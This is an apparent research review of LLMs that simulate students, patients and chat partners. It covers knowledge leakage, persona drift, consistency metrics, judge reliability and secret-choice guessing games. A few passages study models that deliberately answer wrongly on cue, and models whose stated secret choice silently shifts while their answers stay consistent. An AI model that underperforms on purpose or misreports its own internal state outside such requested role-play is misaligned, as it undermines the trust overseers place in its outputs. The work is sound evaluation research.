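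The two conditions with the original history contain the same words and differ only in format. The history is either a record in the system prompt of what a pupil said, or a series of real turns in which the pupil's lines look like the model's own earlier replies. If models were more committed to statements they appear to have made, the real turns should change the result. For GPT-5.3-chat, they made almost no difference in subtraction and perhaps a small one in science.

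With a regenerated history, the model under test writes all the pupil's messages in place of the original ones. The teacher follows the original script from the beginning, and GPT-5 adjusts the teacher's lines when they no longer fit. For instance, if the next line refers to a step that the model never took, GPT-5 rewords it while trying to keep the same hints and pressure. This is the closest of the four to how people would use a simulator, because any mistakes in the transcript are the model's own.

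### Why a conversation might make leakage worse

GPT-5.3-chat's recurrence rate was much higher with either version of the original history than with the question alone, and four of the five model configurations did best with the question alone. A developer who tested Raphael only with separate questions would therefore overestimate its performance.

It is less clear that a long conversation is the cause. The average conversation lengths imply that 47 were with Raphael, and these contained 251 violations, an average of more than five each. So the history before a trigger will often include earlier leaks. A model that reads a transcript in which Raphael has already borrowed correctly may have him do it again. If so, the recurrence rate should fall when the model writes its own history, and in subtraction it fell from 88.3% to 70.0%. But the regenerated conversation may also have taken a different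 course that made the trigger less likely to cause a leak. Replaying the original history with the earlier leaks corrected would separate these explanations, but none of the four conditions does that.

The sample is also small. The published percentages fit 20 subtraction cases and 17 science cases, each run three times, although multiples of those numbers would fit too. With 60 and 51 replies per condition, and treating the replies as independent, the differences from the question-alone condition are:

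| Condition | Subtraction, difference and 95% interval | Science, difference and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| History in the system prompt | 28 points (14 to 43) | 25 points (8 to 43) |
| Regenerated history | 8 points (-9 to 25) | 12 points (-5 to 29) |

These intervals are rough because replies to the same case resemble one another and all conditions use the same cases. Still, the increase is convincing only when the model receives somebody else's transcript. In the more realistic condition, it could be due to chance.

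GPT-5.3-chat's results also show how much a single reply depends on chance. This model produced the original violations, yet when the real-turns condition put it back in nearly the same position, it kept to Caleb's profile 63% of the time in science. A simulator that passes a test once may fail it the next time, so developers should repeat each test several times.

### More reasoning did not help

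Xu and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 with its hidden reasoning effort set to either none or high. When the model was given only the question, high effort led to slightly fewer violations in both scenarios, but it led to slightly more in the three conditions with a conversation.

Hidden reasoning could help or hurt. The model can use it to check what Raphael is allowed to know, but also to work out that 325 - 30 is 295, and once the correct answer is in the text, it may be harder to avoid. Xu and colleagues suggest that the demands of a conversation compete, because the model has to respond to what the teacher wants while keeping up the misconception. That would explain why reasoning helps only when there is no conversation, but they didn't examine the reasoning. The comparison also covers only one model, and the differences are small, so it supports only the conclusion that a developer can't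 rely on more reasoning to keep a simulated pupil in role.

### What a recurrence rate means

The researchers chose all 130 conversations because they contained at least one violation, and then chose cases of leakage from among those. A rate of 90% therefore means that Raphael leaked again 90% of the time in situations where he had leaked before, not that he leaks in 90% of his replies. Violations make up 15% of the replies in the chosen conversations, but the rate across all the conversations that teachers had must be lower, since those without a violation were left out.

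Four LLM judges decided whether each new reply broke the profile. They saw the original bad reply and the human annotator's reason for rejecting it, which could have made them stricter even though they were warned not to assume the new reply was bad too. At least three of them agreed on 86% of the replies, and when people checked about 200 of these, they agreed with the judges' majority on 81%. An error rate near one in five is acceptable for a difference of 28 points but not for one of 8, particularly as the judges saw the conversation in only three of the four conditions.

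The main limit for studying stable beliefs is that Raphael isn't supposed to learn. If a teacher explains borrowing clearly and he uses it on the next problem, the judges should count this as a violation, whereas Do and colleagues' test counts a correct answer after a good explanation in the pupil's favour. A simulator that never changed its mind would have a recurrence rate of zero on these cases, but its Selective Flip Score would also be zero.

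So the test measures persistence, not selective revision. A low recurrence rate would show that the model follows the instruction to keep the misconception, even under pressure from a teacher, but not that it could track a changing belief.

### Trap questions

In *The Imperfect Learner*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a simpler test of leakage. They drew eight concepts at random from US elementary school science standards, told the simulated pupil that it had learned seven of them, and marked the eighth as unknown. A model playing the teacher then wrote ten questions about the unknown concept. Some asked for a definition, some described a situation in which the concept applied, and others were meant to trick the pupil into revealing the underlying model's knowledge.

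The leakage ratio is the share of replies in which the pupil gave a correct answer or explanation instead of showing ignorance. With 100 samples for each model, the results were:

| Model playing the pupil | Leakage ratio |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.23 |
| GPT models | about 0.11 |

The two open models are almost the same size, but one leaked more than twice as often as the other, so size alone evidently doesn't determine how well a model can avoid leaking knowledge. Liu, Yin and colleagues suspect that Qwen3-8B either needs instructions written for this task or tends too strongly to give perfect answers.

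The ratio doesn't measure whether the pupil knows the seven concepts it is supposed to know. A pupil who answered every question with "I don't know" would have a ratio of zero, so a developer should also report accuracy on the learned concepts. A model can more easily play a pupil who doesn't know something than one who believes something false. It can play a pupil who has never heard of borrowing by declining to answer, but to play Raphael it has to work out that his procedure gives 315.

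### Do stronger models leak more or less?

Xu and colleagues found that more capable models generally broke the profile less often, and the trap question results agree. Do and colleagues reported nearly the opposite. In their study, ability is only very weakly related to selectivity when ability is measured separately, but even their largest model flipped after almost any feedback, so the two studies still partly conflict.

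The comparison between models is also biased against GPT-5.3-chat, because Xu and colleagues replayed only cases where that model had failed. GPT-5.5 would probably have looked better than GPT-5.3-chat on these cases even if the two were equally good overall. Comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini is fairer, because none of them produced the original failures.

A third result suggests that ability and control are partly separate. Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein (2026), in *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students*, gave models a list of the maths skills that a pupil had kept and those that the pupil was missing. They tested every combination of four skills for fourth grade and three for fifth grade, with 100 multiple-choice questions per grade. For each of the *K* skills, the target *k* is 1 if the pupil has the skill and 0 if not, and *a* is the share of questions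 answered correctly. The mismatch is

RMSE = √( (1/*K*) Σᵢ (*k*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ)² )

A model that ignored the profile and answered everything correctly would have a mismatch of 0.71 for a pupil missing half of the skills. Instructions alone or examples alone gave mismatches between 0.46 and 0.59. Using both reduced the mismatch to 0.08 in fourth grade and 0.12 in fifth.

All the models did well when asked to play a perfect student, but they differed in how well they could fail on purpose. On fourth-grade skills that the pupil lacked, Claude's performance fell to 7.6% of its normal level. DeepSeek and GPT-4o suppressed these skills less completely, and GPT-4o still got 38% of the fourth-grade fraction questions right when it was supposed to have forgotten fractions.

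Claude's figure is below the 25% that a pupil would get by guessing among four options. To score that low, a model has to recognise the right answer and avoid it. This isn't realistic behaviour for a child, but it shows how knowledge can help a simulator stay in role. Knowledge also helps in simulating Raphael, whose wrong answers require correct arithmetic within each column.

The studies differ in several ways that could affect how stronger models perform:

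| Study | What the prompt specifies | Correct behaviour | Models | Result for stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | The pupil's knowledge and faulty procedure | Keep the misconception | Five configurations of OpenAI models | Generally fewer violations |
| Liu, Yin and colleagues | Learned concepts and one unknown concept | Show ignorance of the unknown concept | Two small open models, GPT models | Less leakage |
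| Apartsin and colleagues | Skills kept and skills missing | Fail only on the missing skills | Claude, DeepSeek, GPT-4o | Good maths doesn't guarantee control |
| Do and colleagues | One wrong answer, without its cause | Change only after relevant feedback | Seven open-weight models | No more selective |
| *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* | The pupil's age and grade | Match real children's scores | Six models, open and commercial | Slightly further from the children |

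The most plausible explanation is that the prompts differ in what they specify. More capable models are better at following complicated instructions, such as a precise profile. But if the prompt contains only a wrong answer or an age, the model has to fill in the rest, and a stronger model is more likely to fill it in with correct knowledge. Chen and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because GPT-OSS-120B applied a described misconception far more often than the small Llama model did.

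However, a profile needs to state the pupil's faulty procedure to help much. *HACHIMI-II* had Qwen3.5-397B, a large recent model, predict what real pupils wrote next in tutoring conversations. On turns where the real pupil made a mistake, the simulated pupil made none in 82–93% of cases. Adding the pupil's history and a general profile barely helped: the share of mistakes where the model made the same kind of mistake as the pupil rose from 15.7% to 17.2% on one set of conversations and from 8.0% to 11.0% on the other. A general profile leaves out the faulty procedure, so the model still has to guess which mistake comes next.

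Xu and colleagues' study and Do and colleagues' have no models in common, so the difference could come from how OpenAI trained its commercial models rather than from what the prompts contained. The definition of success may also matter, because a model that follows instructions closely would do well if told never to learn, even if it couldn't judge which explanations should change a pupil's mind.

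The data count against the strongest reading of the competence paradox, that more knowledge always makes a model worse at playing someone who lacks it, but they don't show that greater capability will solve the problem. An experiment with Raphael could test the explanations by giving the same models either his full procedure or only his wrong answer. Half of the pupils in each group would be told never to learn, and the other half to learn from a good explanation. If the profile is what matters, stronger models should do better only when they receive the procedure. If they then keep the misconception when told never to learn, but give it up after any correction when told that they may learn, they are following an instruction to stay wrong and not tracking what Raphael has understood.

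## Measuring drift and contradiction in long conversations

Xu and colleagues replayed moments when a simulated pupil had already departed from its profile. A persona can also fade gradually, without any single reply standing out. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to capture this by scoring whole conversations in three ways in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*.

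### Three measures of consistency

Suppose a persona with prompt *P* gives the replies *r*₁ … *r*_T in a conversation. An LLM judge, *J*(*x*, *y*), returns 1 if *y* is consistent with *x* and 0 if it isn't. Abdulhai and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B as the judge.

| Measure | Formula | What the judge compares |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-to-line | (1/*T*) Σₜ *J*(*P*, *r*ₜ) | Each reply with the persona prompt |
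| Line-to-line | (1/(*T* − 1)) Σₜ minᵢ *J*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ₜ), for *t* ≥ 2 and *i* < *t* | Each reply with the persona's own earlier replies |
| Q&A | (1/*TK*) Σₜ Σₖ *J*(*a*ₖ, *â*ₜ,ₖ) | The persona's answers to *K* questions with the answers that follow from the prompt |

For the first measure, the judge sees the reply without the surrounding conversation. For the second, it sees the conversation but not the persona prompt. Because the formula takes the minimum, a reply scores 0 if it conflicts with even one earlier reply.

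For the third measure, the judge model first reads the persona prompt and writes five multiple-choice questions about the persona, each with a correct answer *a*ₖ. After each turn, the simulator receives its prompt, the conversation so far and one of the questions, and gives the answer *â*ₜ,ₖ.

### One dialogue, three scores

An invented lesson shows how the measures can give different results. The simulated person is the subtracting pupil, who has never learned to borrow. One diagnostic question asks about the pupil's method, and the other asks for 325 - 74, which this pupil should answer with 351. A 1 in the table means the judge finds no conflict.

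| What the teacher asks | Pupil's reply | Prompt | Earlier lines | Method question | 325 - 74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 264 - 138 | "126. I borrowed a ten." | 0 | – | 1 | 0 |
| 182 - 125 | "57. I borrowed again." | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 187 - 125 | "62. That was easy." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| How do you subtract? | "I always take the little number from the big one." | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

After three replies, the pupil scores 0.33 for prompt-to-line, 1.00 for line-to-line and 0.50 for Q&A. It has left the role completely but hasn't contradicted itself. In the fourth reply the pupil returns to the profile, which raises the prompt-to-line score to 0.50 and the Q&A score to 0.63. But this reply conflicts with the two earlier ones about borrowing, so the line-to-line score falls to 0.67. A pupil who lapses would therefore score higher on line-to-line by staying out of role.

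The pupil's wording also matters. If the second reply had been just "57", a judge who couldn't see the problem would have had no reason to object. A misconception is usually harder to check from a single line than a persona's home town is.

### Students, patients and chat partners

Abdulhai and colleagues ran conversations of 10, 20, 40 and 60 messages, counting both speakers, with three small models. They later added 30 conversations with each of two larger models. The chat partners had detailed life stories, and the patients had conditions such as social anxiety or grief.

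The simulated students' prompts gave them a learning style, such as a liking for stories, but no misconceptions. The test checked whether they kept that style when the teacher taught in another way. In an earlier project, a simulated student had been easy to talk into a style that was easier to teach. Knowing far too much for its age would not lower a student's score unless the judge thought it clashed with the learning style. The student scores therefore measure whether students keep their preferences, and we can learn little from them about whether a simulated learner can hold a wrong belief.

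Each cell gives prompt-to-line, line-to-line and Q&A consistency, in that order.

| Model | Student | Patient | Chat partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 / 0.80 / 0.87 | 0.66 / 0.68 / 0.78 | 0.62 / 0.99 / 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.51 / 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.67 / 0.98 / 0.85 | 0.87 / 0.90 / 0.78 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.73 / 0.98 / 0.89 | 0.86 / 0.96 / 0.81 | 0.96 / 0.98 / 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.95 / 1.00 / 0.91 | 0.64 / 0.89 / 0.77 | 0.97 / 0.99 / 0.85 |
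| Qwen3 32B | 0.97 / 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.46 / 0.89 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.80 |

The larger models scored almost perfectly on the first two measures when playing students and chat partners, but they were no better than smaller models at playing patients. As a patient, Llama 70B matched its prompt about as often as the much smaller Llama 8B, and Qwen3 32B scored lowest.

Simulated people who matched their prompts poorly often still had few contradictions between their lines. The clearest case is Llama 8B's simulated chat partners, which scored 0.62 for agreement with the prompt and 0.99 for line-to-line consistency. Abdulhai and colleagues describe line-to-line consistency as uniformly high, but Llama 8B's simulated patients scored only 0.68 on it, so this isn't a general rule.

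One published conversation shows how the two scores can diverge. According to his prompt, Ethan grew up in Wisconsin and works on sustainability at a brewery. In his first reply, he says he comes from the Pacific Northwest and works for a search-and-rescue charity. His later replies are consistent with this invented biography, describing a cliff rescue and five years with the charity. The judge rejects his first two replies but accepts the next three, because a passion for conservation also fits the Ethan in the prompt. He scores 0.6, although all five replies build on the invented biography.

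Deborah's conversation goes wrong in a different way, because she starts copying her partner. She lives in West Virginia, but her partner keeps praising the parks around Duluth, and by the third exchange she is repeating her partner's sentence about Duluth word for word. A persona that copies its partner can be very consistent with itself as long as the partner doesn't change the subject.

### What happens as conversations get longer

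Abdulhai and colleagues also break down Llama 8B's prompt-to-line scores by length.

| Messages | Student | Patient | Chat partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 40 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 60 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

Only the patients drifted steadily away from their prompts. Because each score is an average over the whole conversation, it also understates how far they had gone by the end. If the 60-message conversations resembled the 40-message ones up to that point, the last 20 messages must have averaged

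(60 × 0.571 − 40 × 0.638) / 20 = 0.44

The same calculation gives 0.81 for the end of the chat partners' conversations, so they seem to have become much more consistent. The score probably rose because people introduce themselves at the start, when a wrong fact is easy to state, and later exchange pleasantries that no life story could contradict. The chat partners are unlikely to have remembered their life stories better after an hour of chat. A rising score can therefore mean that the persona is saying less about itself.

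Abdulhai and colleagues chose to simulate patients because simulated patients tend to be suddenly "cured". For example, a clinically depressed patient is thriving after a few turns of sympathetic listening. The researchers don't count how often this happened. Sudden cures could explain the falling scores, but so could patients slowly opening up.

Other simulated patients have been more consistent. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians read 32 conversations between AI doctors and simulated patients based on real GP records. The patient kept to the assigned persona in 87.5% of them. Half of the sample involved difficult patients, who were disoriented or remembered their medical history badly. The two findings are compatible, since a GP asking about symptoms encourages a patient to recover on the spot much less than a therapist does.

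### How far to trust the judge

Thirty people rated replies from these conversations on a scale from 1 to 6, and Abdulhai and colleagues counted 4 or more as consistent. They conclude that the judge is more reliable than the human raters. But the preprint gives two sets of figures for this comparison. (Fleiss' kappa works like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two raters.)

| | Judge and people | People with each other |
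|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement, in the text | 76.7% | 69.2% |
| Raw agreement, in the tables | 80.0% | 72.9% |
| Fleiss' kappa, in the text | 0.400 | 0.063 |
| Fleiss' kappa, in the tables | 0.552 | 0.303 |

The project page by Abdulhai and colleagues repeats the lower values. The tables are probably more reliable, because they match the averages the text gives for students (0.62) and patients (0.52). An overall average of 0.400 would require the chat partners to average about 0.06, but the tables give 0.49.

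The tables list 49.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.504 for the chat partners' Q&A answers. These numbers must come from different comparisons, because kappa is corrected for chance and can't exceed raw agreement.

With either set, the people agreed only weakly with each other, so being "more reliable than humans" is a modest achievement, and there is no firm standard for checking the judge.

The published examples also contain a labelling error. One student, whose learning style is to connect ideas from different subjects, links Zeus to Greek tragedy, justice and fate. According to the judge's explanations, all five replies fit this style, but three of the explanations end in "YES", which the instructions define as a contradiction. The student therefore scores 0.4 instead of 1.0. One example can't show how common such errors are, but a developer could easily find out by comparing the explanations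 with the labels. This check would be worth doing, particularly because Abdulhai and colleagues went on to use prompt-to-line consistency as a training reward.

### Asking on the side

To ask a side question for the Q&A measure, the researcher copies the conversation, adds the question to the copy, records the answer and deletes the copy. The original conversation is unchanged, so the researcher can repeat the question after every turn. If the pupil answered "I never borrow" in the lesson itself, that answer would stay in the transcript and could keep the pupil in role for the next problem. Researchers use the same technique in guessing games, where the answer is a secret object.

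Side questions only work if the answers depend on the same state that drives the ordinary replies, and they may not. The simulator can still read its persona prompt when it answers, so it can look up a fact such as a home town even if it has been talking like someone else for twenty turns. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) found a related problem in a test of AI agents whose users revise their requests during the conversation. The measured effect of the revisions disappeared when the user restated the complete final request in the closing turns, which gave the agents the information they were supposed to have kept track of.

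A low Q&A score also doesn't necessarily mean that the persona drifted. Mistral's chat partners were consistent with their prompts in 96% of their lines but gave the expected answer to only 79% of the questions. Small models sometimes misread a question, and some questions ask what the persona would do in a given situation, which the prompt may not specify. Asking the questions once before the conversation starts would show how much of the shortfall was there from the beginning.

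Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, build this comparison into their measure. They ask the persona about its concerns, emotions and motivations before the conversation and again at intervals during it. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, *E*, so that answers with similar meanings point in similar directions. If *A*₀ is the answer before the conversation and *A*ₜ the answer at turn *t*, then

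Driftₜ = 1 − cos(*E*(*A*₀), *E*(*A*ₜ))

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so an unchanged answer has a drift of 0. This measure doesn't need a judge to decide what is consistent or a correct answer for the persona, which makes it useful for something like a mood.

The measure compares the persona only with its own first answer, so a simulated pupil who consistently claims to borrow shows no drift, even if the persona was supposed never to borrow. It also measures only how much an answer changes, not whether the new answer contradicts the old one. "I never borrow" and "I always borrow" share a topic and most of their words, so an embedding model may well place them close together, while a chattier version of the same answer could count as a larger change.

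Luo and Laban used the measure to test whether drift occurs partly because a model loses track of who said what. They compared an ordinary transcript with one that labels every message, from each speaker's point of view, as its own or its partner's. They ran 50 personas through three conversations each, with up to 20 messages. The relabelled transcript reduced drift in all three models, most of all in GPT-4o-mini's answers about emotions, where drift fell by three quarters of a standard deviation. When people checked the conversations, they found no more cases of one speaker echoing the other, as Deborah did. So at least some drift comes from how the software labels messages, not from the model's inability to sustain a persona.

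### Does a stated belief predict behaviour?

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* tests the assumption behind side questions more directly. In the Trust Game, the first player has $10 and sends some of it to a second player. The amount triples on the way, and the second player decides how much to return. The models Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B played the first player as 50 different personas.

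Before the game, the researchers asked each model how a trait would affect trust, for example which age group would be the most trusting. They then used Spearman correlation to compare the predicted order with the order of the amounts the personas sent. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and -1 means they are reversed. The table gives the median correlation over nine traits.

| What the model had to predict | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
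|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on trust, without mention of the game | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Effect on trust, after reading the rules | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Dollars sent | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The predictions contain some information but are not reliable. Explaining the game to the models didn't help. Llama 70B, asked without the rules, ranked the age groups in exactly the reverse order. Some of the good results are also less impressive than they look. US citizenship, for example, has only two groups, so the correlation must be 1 or -1, and random guessing would get it right half the time.

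When the models predicted dollar amounts, they also greatly exaggerated how much personality matters. Their forecasts put the share of the variation explained by openness 54 to 56 percentage points too high.

The researchers then put beliefs into the personas' prompts. When the prompt contained a model's own predictions, the correlation rose from 0.40 to 1.00 for Llama 8B and from 0.50 to 0.80 for Llama 70B, but fell from 0.40 to almost zero for Gemma. When the researchers slightly rearranged the predictions first, the correlation between the imposed order and the behaviour was only 0.30 for Llama 70B, 0.08 for Gemma and -0.14 for Llama 8B. The Llama models followed a written belief well when it matched their own predictions. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to simulate a pupil with an unusual misconception.

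All of these are beliefs about groups of people, however, and a model could be wrong about how age affects trust while playing each individual perfectly steadily. A second experiment comes closer to a side question. One persona played up to six rounds against a partner who always returned $1, $3 or $5. The model forecast the amount *ŝ* that it would send in each round, and the researchers compared this with the amount *s* that it did send:

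Error = (1/*R*) Σᵣ |*ŝ*ᵣ − *s*ᵣ|

For most combinations of model and partner, the error grew as the forecast reached further ahead, except for Llama 8B with the two more generous partners, where it stayed level or fell slightly. A growing error doesn't prove that the persona has no stable state, since people would also find it harder to predict their sixth move than their first, but it does make asking a persona what it will do a poor substitute for observing what it does.

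This problem is easy to fix for simulated learners, because a side question can be a task such as 325 - 74. If a simulated pupil describes the faulty method perfectly but gives the correct answer, 251, it isn't using that method.

### Drift from 2024 to 2026

In an influential 2024 study, Li and colleagues let copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other and found significant drift within eight rounds, according to Ko and Geiping's *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026). A model weighs the different parts of its input through a mechanism called attention. Li and colleagues suggested that drift occurs because the prompt receives a smaller share of attention as the conversation grows, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), a study of reminder prompts. Later work found that models of several designs follow their instructions less well in longer conversations.

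Attention decay is a plausible contributing cause, but it can't be the whole explanation. Llama 8B's simulated students scored about the same after 60 messages as after 10, while its simulated patients got steadily worse, even though attention to the prompt had the same chance to decay in both cases. The other speaker's behavior must also matter, and the therapist talking to the patients had instructions to push past superficial answers.

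Ko and Geiping studied where conversations end up by having models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one side for and one against, and comparing embeddings of the replies. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation started in a region of embedding space that all the models shared and moved towards one typical of that model. The same happened when neither side had a position to defend, and repeated runs ended in similar places.

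They also compute a separation score, which divides the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own replies. All eight models scored above 1, from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Ko and Geiping take this as evidence of separate regions. But the score can't be below 1. The average squared distance between two groups equals the spread of the first, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centres:

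score = 1 + (spread of B / spread of A) + (distance between centres)² / spread of A

Two models with identical final replies would score 2, and four of the eight scored less than that. The repeated runs are therefore better evidence than the score.

When two different models debated, each moved towards the other's usual region, but Claude Haiku 4.5 changed little and drew its partners towards its own, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Luo and Laban found a similar effect with personas. When GPT-4o-mini played the same persona several times, its conversations were on average 0.09 apart if its partner was also GPT-4o-mini, and 0.34 apart if the partner was DeepSeek-V3.2. A simulated pupil's drift score therefore depends partly on the tutor, as Moreau-Pernet's scores for whole conversations did.

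These newer results concern style and subject matter more than belief. For example, a debater can pick up its opponent's phrases and still oppose the motion. Researchers have also looked for drift in models' activations, where changes of style and persona might be easier to tell apart.

### When the persona ought to change

The most serious objection to all these measures is that they count every change as a fault. Henry, one of the simulated patients, is a construction manager who hides his feelings behind jokes. He brushes the therapist off for four replies, then admits in the fifth, "I'm afraid of getting exposed, I guess". The therapist had been trying to get him to talk about his feelings, but the judge marks the reply as inconsistent because Henry is supposed to hide them.

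Simulated learners would score even lower. A pupil might describe the smaller-from-larger method in five replies, hear a good explanation of borrowing, and then describe borrowing in the next five. The prompt-to-line score would be 0.50. The line-to-line score would be 4/9 (0.44), because all of the last five replies conflict with the first five. A pupil who ignored the explanation would score 1.00 on both. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their approach "may in fact penalize justified shifts in tone or perspective".

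One response is to separate what must stay fixed from what may change. *PsyInterviewee* (2026), which simulates patients in mental health interviews, keeps the patient's clinical facts *T* constant:

*T*ₜ₊₁ = *T*ₜ = *T*

Every clinical claim in a reply has to follow from *T*, so the patient can't start reporting insomnia because the interviewer suggested it. How much the patient reveals, and how warmly, may depend on the conversation. Under this rule, Henry could become more open during the interview but couldn't invent a divorce. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) similarly counts a contradiction only when a simulated user conflicts with a fixed attribute. People judge separately whether changes in the user's state make sense.

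This works well for a diagnosis or a date of birth. A misconception fits neither category, because it should stay the same for part of the lesson and then change for a good reason.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, offer a measure that allows for this. They designed it for a different purpose, which is checking an assistant's record of what its user prefers. The record gives a probability *b*ₜ to each possible preference. If *z*ₜ is the preference that the evidence supports at turn *t*, the drift at that turn amounts to

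1 − *b*ₜ(*z*ₜ)

The reference *z*ₜ can change. If a user who liked long answers clearly says they now want short ones, *z*ₜ changes, and a record that still favours long answers after that has drifted. A passing remark or pressure from someone else does not change *z*ₜ. Zhang and colleagues also report separately how often the record is right when it should change and how often it stays the same when it should not change, which is close to the distinction between selective revision and persistence.

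The test dialogues first establish a preference, then add ambiguous hints, and finally apply pressure such as appeals to authority or urgency. The best existing method had a drift of 12.6%, compared with 10.1% for the proposed system, which decides explicitly whether to accept, postpone or ignore each piece of evidence. That system accepted unsupported changes 11.6% of the time when the preference was already established, but 20.9% when the pressure came first. If simulated pupils behave similarly, they should be easier to argue out of a misconception before they have used it.

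For the subtracting pupil, *z*ₜ would be the faulty method until the teacher explains borrowing, and borrowing after that. The pupil who learns to borrow halfway through the lesson would then have no drift, while the one who ignores the explanation would drift for the rest of the lesson. An ordinary simulator keeps no record of probabilities, but a researcher could estimate them by posing the same subtraction problem in many copies of the conversation and counting how often each answer appears.

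Choosing the reference is harder for a pupil than for a user's preferences. A researcher can take a user's newly stated preference as given, but a child who hears one good explanation may or may not understand it. If, say, 60% of real children borrowed correctly after that explanation, a single simulated pupil could succeed or fail without either result being an error. The researcher would have to run many lessons and check whether about 60% of the simulated pupils started borrowing correctly.

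## Testing a choice that was never written down

Measuring drift requires something to compare a persona with, such as its prompt or its first answer. In a guessing game, the model has to choose something secretly and keep to it, so the conversation contains no record of the choice to compare its later answers with.

### The twenty-questions argument

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes/no questions. Shanahan and colleagues consider what happens when a person tells a language model to think of an object without naming it. Their argument has four steps:

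1. The model's next reply depends only on the text so far and on a random draw.
2. The text doesn't contain an object, only a claim to have thought of one.
3. The model can therefore only give answers that fit its earlier answers, and each answer reduces the number of objects that are still possible.
4. When the person gives up, the model names one of the objects that remain.

They also propose generating the last reply again as a check. A person who had thought of a candle would say "candle" both times, but the model will sometimes name a different object that fits the earlier answers just as well. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns this into a web application for students and compares it to a version of the game described by the physicist John Wheeler, in which nobody chooses an object at the start.

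The argument would be wrong if, in two games with identical transcripts, a model reliably revealed a candle in one and a violin in the other, because something besides the text would have to store the choice. Revealing a candle in every game would be weaker evidence against the argument, because the opening instruction alone might make a candle the likely answer. That would still be a choice of a sort, and one could test whether the model's yes/no answers fitted a candle from the start.

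### Ten candidates and one secret

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on this argument. They gave a model ten candidates, either numbers between 0 and 99 or words such as "panda", and told it to choose one secretly. A second model asked the yes/no questions. After each turn, the researchers asked the first model, in a copy of the conversation, which candidate it had selected. Each candidate had an index from 0 to 9, so the model could answer with a single token. For some models, the researchers could also read the probability of each candidate.

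They distinguish two kinds of failure. External inconsistency means that the model's answers contradict each other, for example if it says that the number is below 50 and later that it is above 60. Implicit inconsistency means that the answers fit together but the candidate named in the side answers changes. The drift rate measures how often this happens:

Drift rate = number of changes / number of turns

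In this invented game, the candidates are 7, 12, 24, 35, 41, 58, 63, 70, 86 and 92.

| Turn | Question | Answer | Numbers still possible | Side answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | All ten | 35 |
| 1 | Is it above 20? | Yes | Eight | 35 |
| 2 | Is it even? | No | 35, 41, 63 | 63 |
| 3 | Is it above 60? | No | 35, 41 | 41 |
| 4 | Is it 35? | No | 41 | 41 |

The side answer changes twice in four turns, so the drift rate is 50%. The person asking the questions wouldn't notice, because 41 fits every answer. On the third turn, the model said in the game that the number was not above 60, even though it had just named 63 in the copy, so the side answer can't have determined its reply.

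The drift rate counts only changes in the most likely candidate. To measure smaller shifts, Luo and colleagues also compare the probabilities *P* at successive turns, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(*P*ₜ ‖ *P*ₜ₋₁) = Σₑ *P*ₜ(*e*) ln [*P*ₜ(*e*) / *P*ₜ₋₁(*e*)]

Suppose the probabilities after turn 2 are 0.5 for 63, 0.3 for 35 and 0.2 for 41, and after turn 3 they are 0.6 for 41 and 0.4 for 35. The divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.77. A player who had really chosen 41 would put all the probability on it each time and score 0. A positive score doesn't mean that the model is behaving erratically, because keeping track of the answers can also produce one. If the model gave three numbers equal probability and an answer then ruled one out, the divergence would be ln 1.5, or 0.41.

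### What the models did

The table gives the average drift rate and the share of games in which an LLM judge found a contradiction. (Luo and colleagues define the second measure as the share *without* a violation, but they mark lower values as better and discuss them as violations, so the definition must be the wrong way round.)

| Model | Numbers: drift | Numbers: contradiction | Words: drift | Words: contradiction |
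|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 43% | 11% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6, reasoning | 29% | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 38% | 81% | 38% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1, reasoning | 54% | 29% | 27% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 12% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 71% | 0% | 33% | 2% |

The target changed at least once in nearly every game. GPT-4o never contradicted itself, although its side answers changed in every game, so a test that checks only for contradictions would have missed the problem. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025) includes such a test, in which the model loses as soon as one of its answers contradicts the others.

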